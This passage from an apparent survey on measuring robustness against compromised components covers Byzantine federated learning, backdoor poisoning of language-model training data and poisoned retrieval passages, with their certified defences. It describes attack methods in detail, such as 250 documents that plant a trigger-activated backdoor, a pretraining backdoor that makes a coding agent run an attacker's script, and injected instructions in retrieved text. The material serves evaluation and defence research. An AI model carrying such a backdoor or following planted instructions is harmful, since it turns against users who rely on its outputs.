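Researchers studying attacks on earlier kinds of machine learning had already recommended publishing whole curves. Battista Biggio and colleagues promoted the "security evaluation curve", which plots a system's performance against the strength of the attack. For a spam filter, strength might be the number of words a spammer can change in each message. For an attack on training data, it might be the share of training examples the attacker supplies, which gives a robustness curve over the compromised fraction.

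Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave similar advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), mostly for image classifiers. They recommended plotting accuracy against how much an attacker may alter each image, and checking that accuracy collapses when there is no limit. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty. A similar check for the assistants with ten passages would be to let the attacker write all ten. If nearly every answer were still safe, the evaluator should suspect that the attacks were too weak or that the assistant was refusing to answer.

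Evaluators of AI agents have followed this advice in part. The follow-up test to the spring 2025 contest gave results at 1, 10 and 100 queries, and the Opus 4.6 card gave them for up to 200 attempts, so both showed how risk grows as an attacker keeps trying. Gray Swan's rankings and b3 give each model a single score. None of these results shows what happens as an attacker gains control of a second or third document. Extending the indirect prompt injection contest to test this looks feasible, since Gray Swan has released the scenarios and judging software from the first round. An evaluator could place an attack in one email, then two, then three, while keeping the inbox size and number of attempts fixed, and plot how often the assistant misses the deadline.

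## Compromised clients in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices. Google's keyboard app Gboard, for example, learns to predict the next word without sending what people type to Google. The components here are the participating phones or institutions, which researchers call clients. An attacker who controls some of them can send harmful changes to a model that everyone else will use. Researchers have plotted performance against the fraction of compromised clients since at least 2019.

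Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. The client sends back an update, which lists how much to change each of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour).
4. The server combines the updates into one, applies it to the model and starts the next round.

The server never sees the clients' data, so it has to judge their updates by comparing them with each other. The aggregation rule, the formula that combines the updates, is a statistical estimator because it takes a set of values, some of them possibly bad, and returns a typical one. The breakdown point therefore carried over to federated learning almost unchanged.

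### Four ways to combine updates

Suppose four honest clients want to raise a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and a compromised client sends 50.

- Averaging gives 10.16, and a larger number would push it further.
- Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.23.
- Multi-Krum scores each update by its squared distance from its nearest neighbours, then averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. With two neighbours, the compromised update scores nearly 5,000 and one of the 0.2s scores 0.01, so the 50 drops out.
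- Norm-bounding shrinks any update above a maximum size. If the maximum is 0.5, the 50 becomes 0.5 and the average is 0.26.

A real update has thousands or millions of parameters. Trimmed mean treats each parameter separately, while Multi-Krum and norm-bounding operate on the update as a whole.

None of the three robust rules removes the attacker's influence completely. If the compromised client sent −50 instead, the trimmed mean would be 0.17. A small push in the same direction every round could add up.

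Averaging has a breakdown point of $1/n$ for $n$ clients. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (2025) gives the classical breakdown point of 0.5 for the median of each parameter. Sources disagree about trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit just under half for trimmed mean and for Krum, the original version of Multi-Krum, which keeps only one update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives 25% for trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum's limit depends on how many updates the server keeps. Under the condition stated in *Back to the Drawing Board*, a server that receives 100 updates can tolerate 48 compromised clients if it keeps one update, but only 23 if it keeps 50.

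Norm-bounding resembles Davies and Gather's clipped mean and, like it, never breaks down by the classical definition. But if most clients are compromised, they can still choose which direction the model moves in. Shejwalkar and colleagues list norm-bounding's theoretical robustness as "not established".

### Harm below the stated limits

Fang and colleagues tested the robust rules against an attacker who designed updates to get past them. They simulated 100 devices, 20 of them compromised, and the attacker saw only the data on those 20. They gave the server an unrealistic advantage by setting its rules based on the exact number of compromised devices.

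On images of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate of a neural network from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median and from 6% to 14% under trimmed mean. On images of ten kinds of clothing, Krum's error rate rose from 16% to 90%, which is what random guessing would give. By Xuming He's criterion, Krum had broken down with 20% of clients compromised, although its theoretical limit for 100 clients is 48%. When the same 20 clients sent random noise, Krum's error rate hardly changed on either dataset, so it would have looked safe in a test with random faults.

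The theorems behind these rules can still be correct. They describe how the error shrinks as clients collect more data, but only up to a constant factor, so the same theorem could hold if the error were a hundred times larger. Fang and colleagues found that their attacks started to have a noticeable effect when 10% to 15% of devices were compromised.

Differences between honest clients also lower the limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured these with gradients, which show how each client's data would change the model. They assumed that the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most

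$$G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \text{mean gradient} \rVert^2.$$

$G$ sets a fixed amount of disagreement, and $B$ sets how fast disagreement can grow with the size of the mean gradient. It has been proved that no method can guarantee a useful result once the compromised fraction reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. This threshold is the usual one half when $B = 0$ and falls to one quarter when $B^2 = 2$.

They also proved a minimum for the worst-case error before that point. For a standard class of well-behaved training problems and a compromised fraction $\delta$, the minimum is proportional to

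$$\frac{\delta}{1-(2+B^2)\,\delta}.$$

With $B^2 = 2$, the formula gives 0.17 when 10% of clients are compromised, 1 at 20%, and infinity at 25%, the breakdown point. It plays the same role as the maxbias curve in statistics. An attacker who doubles their share of clients from 10% to 20% raises the minimum error sixfold without reaching the breakdown point.

The proof resembles Oja's argument, with two groups of clients in place of the two clusters of numbers. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest clients each had images from only one class, and one to nine Byzantine clients joined them. All four robust rules, including Krum and the median, failed once the Byzantine share passed one quarter.

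Some servers average clients' updates in small groups before applying a robust rule, to reduce these differences. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) points out that with groups of two, this can cut the breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25. One bad client spoils its pair's average, so a quarter of the clients can spoil half the pairs if each bad client lands in a different pair.

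### How many phones could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on these attacks did not reflect how companies use federated learning. Papers on attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, 25% is 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion to buy at the paper's estimate of about $25 each. An attacker could hijack phones instead, but anyone able to control that many could probably make more money from bank fraud.

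Their own limits depended on the type of attack. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data on a phone, and the phone's normal software computes the update. They considered this realistic for up to 0.1% of clients. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the phone and can send any update, and they allowed only 0.01%. In an app with a billion installations, these limits still amount to 1 million and 100,000 phones.

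They then tested plain averaging, which a single unrestricted client can break in theory. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% poisoned their model updates. These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section reports losses of about five points for data poisoning and two for model poisoning, so the size of each loss is uncertain.

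Averaging did better than the theory suggests partly because the server picked only 50 of the 34,000 clients in each round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, that is about three clients, and the server picks one of them roughly once every 200 rounds.

The choice of score probably helped as well, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. In about nine out of ten runs of 500 rounds, the server would pick a compromised client at least once, and one huge update can wreck an average. A model ruined near the end of training would still be scored on its earlier accuracy. The results are reassuring for a company that saves earlier versions and can tell which is best, but much less so for one that uses the final model.

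The robust rules did better, mostly losing less than one percentage point of accuracy with 1% of clients compromised. Norm-bounding, the simplest of them, protected the model about as well as Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. With 10% of clients compromised on FEMNIST, trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding, even though 10% is well below trimmed mean's stated limit and norm-bounding has no stated limit. Choosing the rule with the highest theoretical breakdown point would therefore have been a mistake here.

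Fang and colleagues concluded that robust aggregation rules were vulnerable, while Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that they were more than sufficient. The results are compatible because they mostly cover different shares of compromised clients. Damage barely rises until about 1% of clients are compromised, and it becomes serious somewhere above 10%. A company whose attackers can realistically compromise 0.1% of clients needs to know how much damage to expect in that low range, which a breakdown point alone would not describe.

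### The price of robustness when nobody attacks

A robust rule can discard useful information from honest clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules without an attack on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, split unevenly among 1,000 clients. The table shows their results and each rule's stated limit. Bulyan combines Krum and trimmed mean.

| Rule | Compromised fraction it should tolerate | Accuracy without an attack |
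|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | No established limit | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 25% or just under 50%, depending on the source | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 25% | 86.2% |
| Median | Just under 50% | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | Just under 25% | 81.1% |
| Krum | Just under 50% | 46.9% |

Krum probably did so badly because it uses only one client's update per round, and with unevenly distributed data no single client is representative. If an evaluator required 80% accuracy, Krum's breakdown point would be 0, since it misses that threshold even without an attack. Two methods with certificates also reduced accuracy, to 74.2% and 64.1%.

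The loss of accuracy can also depend on the settings of the server's aggregation rule. When Fang and colleagues set trimmed mean to discard more values, the model became harder to attack but slightly less accurate on clean data. A company that expects few attacks may therefore choose a lower breakdown point.

### Recent tests still use large fractions

Many newer papers still use high percentages of malicious clients. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) used 20%. *FedLNS* (2026), which studied federated training of language models, tested up to 40% of 200 clients. *FedLAD* (2025) tested from 20% to 80% and found that attacks on existing defences succeeded far more often once over half the clients were malicious, because those defences rely on an honest majority.

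In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also called such fractions unrealistic, but proposed 1% to 10%. That is 10 to 1,000 times the limits of Shejwalkar and colleagues, so researchers who agree that the usual figures are too high still disagree about what is realistic. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only three listed a robust aggregation rule among their security features.

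They also objected to tests in which the same number of attackers takes part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four of the 10 in 99% of rounds. But an attacker may not need that many in every round, and one who controls only 20 clients would still have at least four in about 11% of rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen trigger. With random client selection and realistic differences between clients, several attacks became weaker or less stable, though some still worked well on images and text. Attack success did not always rise with the number of compromised clients. True robustness never rises as more clients are compromised, so if measured robustness rises, the evaluator hasn't found the worst attack at the higher fraction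 of compromised clients. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging attack success over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much it varies, since the final round alone can be misleading.

Newer attacks have also made it somewhat easier to imagine an attacker controlling a large fraction of clients. In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), the compromised clients never communicate with each other, so an attacker could in principle spread malware and leave each phone to act alone. With 20% of clients compromised, the attack cut accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 percentage points under averaging, and by 12 to 15 points under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Several newer defences did far worse than these three older rules, losing about 80 points. The most reliable defence lost 7 points, but it compares updates with a small trusted dataset on the server, which Mouri and colleagues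 consider contrary to the purpose of federated learning. Compromising 20% of clients would still mean infecting 200,000 phones in every million.

### When the clients are hospitals

One compromised hospital in a group of four is a compromised fraction of 25%, which would be far-fetched for phones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested groups of four and six clients using real medical datasets. Some aggregation rules cannot tolerate even one attacker in groups this small. Krum needs at least five clients to do so, and Bulyan needs seven.

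Hospitals also differ greatly in size. In one dataset of skin images, the largest of six centres held 53.4% of the training data. Giving larger centres more weight raised the accuracy of plain averaging from 49.6% to 54.8%. But a weighted median is the value at which the cumulative weight reaches one half, so a centre with 53.4% of the weight always determines it. The other five centres had no influence, even without an attack. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43.1% under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under weighted averaging.

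If the largest centre is compromised, it controls the model completely. The weighted median's breakdown point is therefore 1/6 as a fraction of centres, but still about one half as a fraction of images.

Malkani also separated the harm an attacker does from the loss of the attacker's honest contribution. In a group of four hospitals predicting heart disease, accuracy under the unweighted median fell by about 19 percentage points whether Cleveland, the largest, was compromised or absent, so the rule had blocked the attack almost perfectly. With the skin images and the weighted median, losing the largest centre's data caused a drop of 11.4 points, and the attack itself caused a further drop of 25.1.

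A robustness curve for an AI agent could mix up the same two effects: the harm done by a poisoned document and the loss of the useful document it often replaces. For the assistant that reads ten passages, an evaluator could separate them by comparing its score with three passages poisoned to its score with the same three deleted.

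## Poisoned documents in training data

A federated model has a known number of clients, so the fraction compromised is a natural way to describe an attacker. This fraction works less well for a language model's training documents. In the largest experiment so far, 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt a model whether it trained on 12 billion or 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

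Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection of web pages and other documents, a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker may be able to add documents to this collection without access to the developer's systems. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, which is a behavior set off by a trigger such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

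Earlier experiments usually fixed the attacker's share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) mostly used 0.1%, and found that a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish still worked at 0.001%. But it trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas in practice developers train larger models on more. A fixed percentage was therefore also a fixed amount of poison, so the results couldn't show whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

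### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Eight combinations of model and dataset size, three document counts and three random seeds gave 72 models.

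The poisoned documents paired a trigger phrase with random text. To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled.

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The smallest model was the least affected by 250 documents. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the larger models. With 500 documents, the increase at all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

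The researchers tried only three counts, so the smallest number of poisoned documents that works could be anywhere from 101 to 250, and could differ between models. But these results are precise enough to rule out the possibility that an attack needs a fixed fraction of the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model had almost 22 times as much training data as the 600-million-parameter model. If an attack needed a fixed fraction, about 2,200 documents would be too few for the larger model, because 100 were too few for the smaller one. Yet 250 were enough for the larger model.

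### The same attack as a fraction

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of each model's training data these tokens make up, and how many poisoned documents each dataset would need to match the smallest model's share.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
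|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If an attack needs $m^*$ poisoned documents in a dataset of $n$, the breakdown point is $m^*/n$. When $m^*$ stays the same, this fraction shrinks as the dataset grows, although the attacker's task is unchanged. Someone comparing breakdown points would therefore conclude that the largest model was 22 times easier to poison than the smallest.

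Using a percentage from a small model to set a limit for a large one is more dangerous. Suppose a developer tests the 600-million-parameter model by poisoning 0.001% of its training data. That is about 71 documents, so the attack would presumably fail. But 0.001% of the 13-billion-parameter model's data is about 1,550 documents, six times the number that worked.

The number of documents an attacker can poison may still grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a common pretraining dataset. In a 260-billion-token dataset with the same mix of sources, that would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times what the attack needed. They concluded that larger models become easier to poison, because their training data has more places to insert documents while the number required hardly changes. The attack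 would get neither easier nor harder for an attacker who controls only a fixed number of pages.

A document is also a somewhat arbitrary unit. Anthropic pointed out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. An evaluator should therefore report the number of poisoned documents, their average length and the size of the dataset, so that readers can calculate any of the fractions.

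### What changes the number

To test the pattern with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a version saved halfway through. They trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the share.

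The share of poisoned examples in each batch made more difference. A model trains on examples in batches and updates its parameters once per batch. When more of each batch was poisoned, the attack took more poisoned examples to succeed, possibly because it requires a certain number of updates in a row on poisoned data. With batches of 1,024 examples, all poisoned, the attack took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. So although the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, it depended on how they were distributed across batches.

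Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents, but they had only three cases to compare and found no clear pattern.

The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of how to behave. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except those containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a language-switching test on GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples brought the attack's success rate above 80% whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

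For GPT-3.5-turbo, they fitted a formula for the success rate $A$ with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$A = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/A)}\right).$$

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset, but the experiments required more. The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

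A later experiment found a similar number but reported it as a percentage. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning dataset was enough for a success rate above 90%. The dataset had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals, so 2% of the refusals is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole dataset.

### Harder behaviours and full training

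Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a small simulation, they trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. Cutting the attack's success on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30% took at least 100 such examples, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia.

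In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour from pretraining through agent training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. The backdoor made an agent write a command that would download and run the attacker's script. With 0.1% of 100 billion tokens poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest agent wrote the command in 50.9% of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts.

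However, Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens long, so together they contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which is slightly more text than in the earlier study, and the final success rate never exceeded 1.4%. The number of documents needed evidently depends on the behaviour and on the post-training that follows.

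It is less clear whether the number stays constant for this harder behaviour. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. As before, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries worked. The poisoned share of the data fell steadily from 0.07% to 0.01% as the models grew, so neither the count nor the fraction explains the results. But each figure comes from a single training run, and chance can make a large difference. In the main tests, success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% between runs that differed only in their random seed.

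Findings also differ on whether backdoors survive clean post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning* reports that training on clean preference data, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated its backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that similar training barely affected theirs. Both used safety preferences from the same public collection, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This training directly opposes the first backdoor, which makes the model comply with such requests, but has little to do with the second, a command triggered by a file path.

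### When clean data matter

Clean data can make poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned another copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, on only these lists, it never answered in German. When they also fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. The ordinary lists probably helped the model associate German with the name rather than with the task of writing numbers.

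In datasets of 30,000 examples, the German response rate was zero with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were. An evaluator who tested only the fully poisoned dataset, expecting it to be the worst case, would have missed the backdoor. A measured robustness curve can recover like this if the evaluator keeps adding the same kind of poison, although the true curve can't.

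The count alone doesn't predict the result either, since the same 5,000 lists had no effect or a strong one depending on the clean data. But the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time, and 1,500 did so 70% of the time. Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning on specially constructed data, so their results don't overturn the finding for pretraining, where clean text always far outnumbers the poison.

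For some kinds of damage, the fraction is probably the better unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison worsened a model's predictions on clean text. They found that

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The trigger for a backdoor hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict the backdoor. General corruption interferes with things that clean text also teaches, so dilution should help.

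An attacker's influence on a model's opinions also seems to grow gradually with the share of the training data they poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied comments planted in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. After fine-tuning, the increases were 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points.

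### Certificates that state a count

A good defence could tolerate more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $q$ clean examples to make an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $n/q$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$. For a task that needs 1,000 clean examples, the limit would be around 1,000 poisoned examples in a million and 10,000 in ten million, or 0.1% in both cases. If the conjecture is right, the near-constant count is a weakness of ordinary training that a better method might avoid.

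In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed a defence for image classifiers that gives each prediction a certificate, a number of poisoned training examples guaranteed not to change it. The defence splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding one poisoned example can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 36 models vote for "cat" and 15 for "dog". Ten poisoned examples could switch at most ten votes, and "cat" would still win by 26 to 25. An eleventh could reverse the result, so the certificate for this image is ten.

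A lead of at least $2k+1$ votes guarantees that $k$ added or removed examples can't change the answer. Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 such changes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, but against only nine on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds on the number of changes needed to alter an answer, whereas the number of documents in a successful attack is an upper bound. Making a poisoned document longer doesn't help the attacker against this defense, because the whole document still goes to one part of the training data.

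Protecting pretraining against 250 documents in this way would take a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. Splitting the 260-billion-token dataset equally would give each model about half a billion tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset that Souly and colleagues used. The models would be much weaker, and every answer would require running all of them.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text produced by fine-tuned models. Text is harder to certify than a single label because changing one word can affect everything after it, and many different wordings are harmless. So Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a specific harmful output. In one test, they certified that over 90% of outputs were safe from such an attack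 if nine examples were changed. For an agent's tool calls, the guarantees covered changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. Splitting the data also cut the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, but running many models for each answer remained slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduced the delay but weakened the guarantees.

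## Poisoned passages in retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for the $k$ passages most relevant to a question, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. AI search engines and many company assistants that answer from internal files work this way. An attacker who plants a false passage in the collection can affect the next answer, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it.

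The retriever usually turns the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. Since the model reads only those passages, "compromised fraction" can mean the attacker's share of the whole corpus or of the retrieved passages. An attacker who plants five passages in a corpus of a million controls 0.0005% of the corpus, but 100% of the retrieved passages if the retriever returns only those five.

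### Planted passages and retrieved passages

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured both fractions. They took 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages supporting it, as many as the retriever returned. The table shows the results for Google's PaLM 2 when the attacker could not see the corpus or query the system.

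| Dataset | Passages in corpus | Planted share of corpus, per question | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.00019% | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.00010% | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00006% | 89% | 91% |

The attack's success depended on the proportion of retrieved passages that were planted. When Zou and colleagues planted false passages on Natural Questions without taking extra steps to get them retrieved, that proportion fell to 48% and the success rate fell to 69%. Success also fell when the retriever returned more than five passages, because the additional ones were genuine. Planting more than five made little difference while the retriever still returned only five. Adding millions of unrelated documents to the corpus would shrink the attacker's share of the corpus but would not protect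 against the attack, because the retriever would not return those documents.

An attacker may not need to control most of the retrieved passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on recent-news questions from the RealtimeQA dataset. Malicious instructions in one of ten passages cut its accuracy from 69% to 5%. For any accuracy threshold between those two figures, the undefended system's breakdown point is 1/10.

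### Voting on separate answers

Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a malicious passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. For multiple-choice questions, the answers can be counted as votes.

Suppose ten passages produce seven votes for the right answer, two for the runner-up and one for something else. The attacker does best by replacing passages that supported the right answer with ones that support the runner-up, so each replacement cuts the lead by two. After two replacements the right answer still leads 5 to 4, but after three it trails 4 to 5. The certificate for this question therefore covers up to two replaced passages. The same rule applies to Levine and Feizi's vote among models trained on separate data.

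The same votes can give a larger certificate against a weaker attacker. Xiang and colleagues mainly studied an attacker who adds passages, which push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top ten. If the three passages that didn't support the right answer rank lowest, the first three additions remove only those, and the right answer leads 7 to 3. A fourth addition leaves it ahead 6 to 4, so the certificate covers four passages. If the three lowest-ranked passages all supported the right answer, the certificate covers only two.

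Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count. With the default settings and ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two. One malicious passage therefore can't introduce "Fuji" if no genuine answer contains it, but two could. To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could get past the cutoff, generate a response for every combination, and take the worst one.

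With one malicious passage in ten, Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of at least 71% on multiple-choice questions. For short answers on RealtimeQA, the certified figure was 38% and accuracy under the attacks tested was 72%, so the true worst-case accuracy is between the two. An evaluator with a threshold of 35% would know that the breakdown point was at least 2/10, but one with a threshold of 60% could not tell whether a single malicious passage was enough to push accuracy below it.

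Certified accuracy fell gradually as Xiang and colleagues allowed more malicious passages, and reached zero when they allowed five out of ten. They point out that useful genuine passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person could not work out the answer from the passages alone. Irrelevant passages don't count, so if only three of the ten help to answer a question, no defence that relies on the passages can guarantee a correct answer against three malicious ones.

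Putting several passages in each group gives the model more text to use for each answer. In one version of RobustRAG, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of ordinary accuracy. But they also reduced certified accuracy, because fewer groups voted and one bad passage could spoil a whole group's answer.

### Newer guarantees and their conditions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also generates a separate answer from each passage, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. With a perfect contradiction detector, it would recover exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half were malicious.

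For an imperfect detector, the guarantee allows at most one fifth of the passages to be malicious, and it holds only with high probability, for a large enough number of passages. With 20 passages, four of them malicious, it also requires the detector to report a false contradiction between genuine answers less than about 3% of the time. The detector that Shen and colleagues chose was wrong in about 9% of cases on a standard test, but that figure includes other kinds of mistake, so it doesn't settle whether the detector meets the condition.

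*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGPart, a method designed to stop the retriever from returning poisoned documents at all. RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments. It then searches once with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often.

The component in RAGPart's guarantee is a fragment of a document. The proof assumes that one poisoned fragment in a combination is harmless, so a combination is bad only if it contains at least two. Five fragments in combinations of three give ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, three combinations are bad, and the guarantee holds because they are a minority. If three are poisoned, seven combinations are bad and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also weakens as the attacker adds poisoned documents. With $a$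 poisoned documents, the bad share of combinations must be below $1/(a+1)$. A share of 3/10 is low enough for two documents but too high for three, however large the corpus is.

The companion method, RAGMask, hides short stretches of a document and deletes any that turn out to account for much of its similarity to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both methods with four retrievers and found that they made poisoned documents less likely to be retrieved. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask did slightly less harm to ordinary searches. Neither can reliably stop a plausible false statement such as "The capital of France is Berlin", which is as relevant to the question as the truth. This is a serious gap, because Zou and colleagues found that on HotpotQA, false passages with nothing added to attract the retriever still made up 99% of those it returned.

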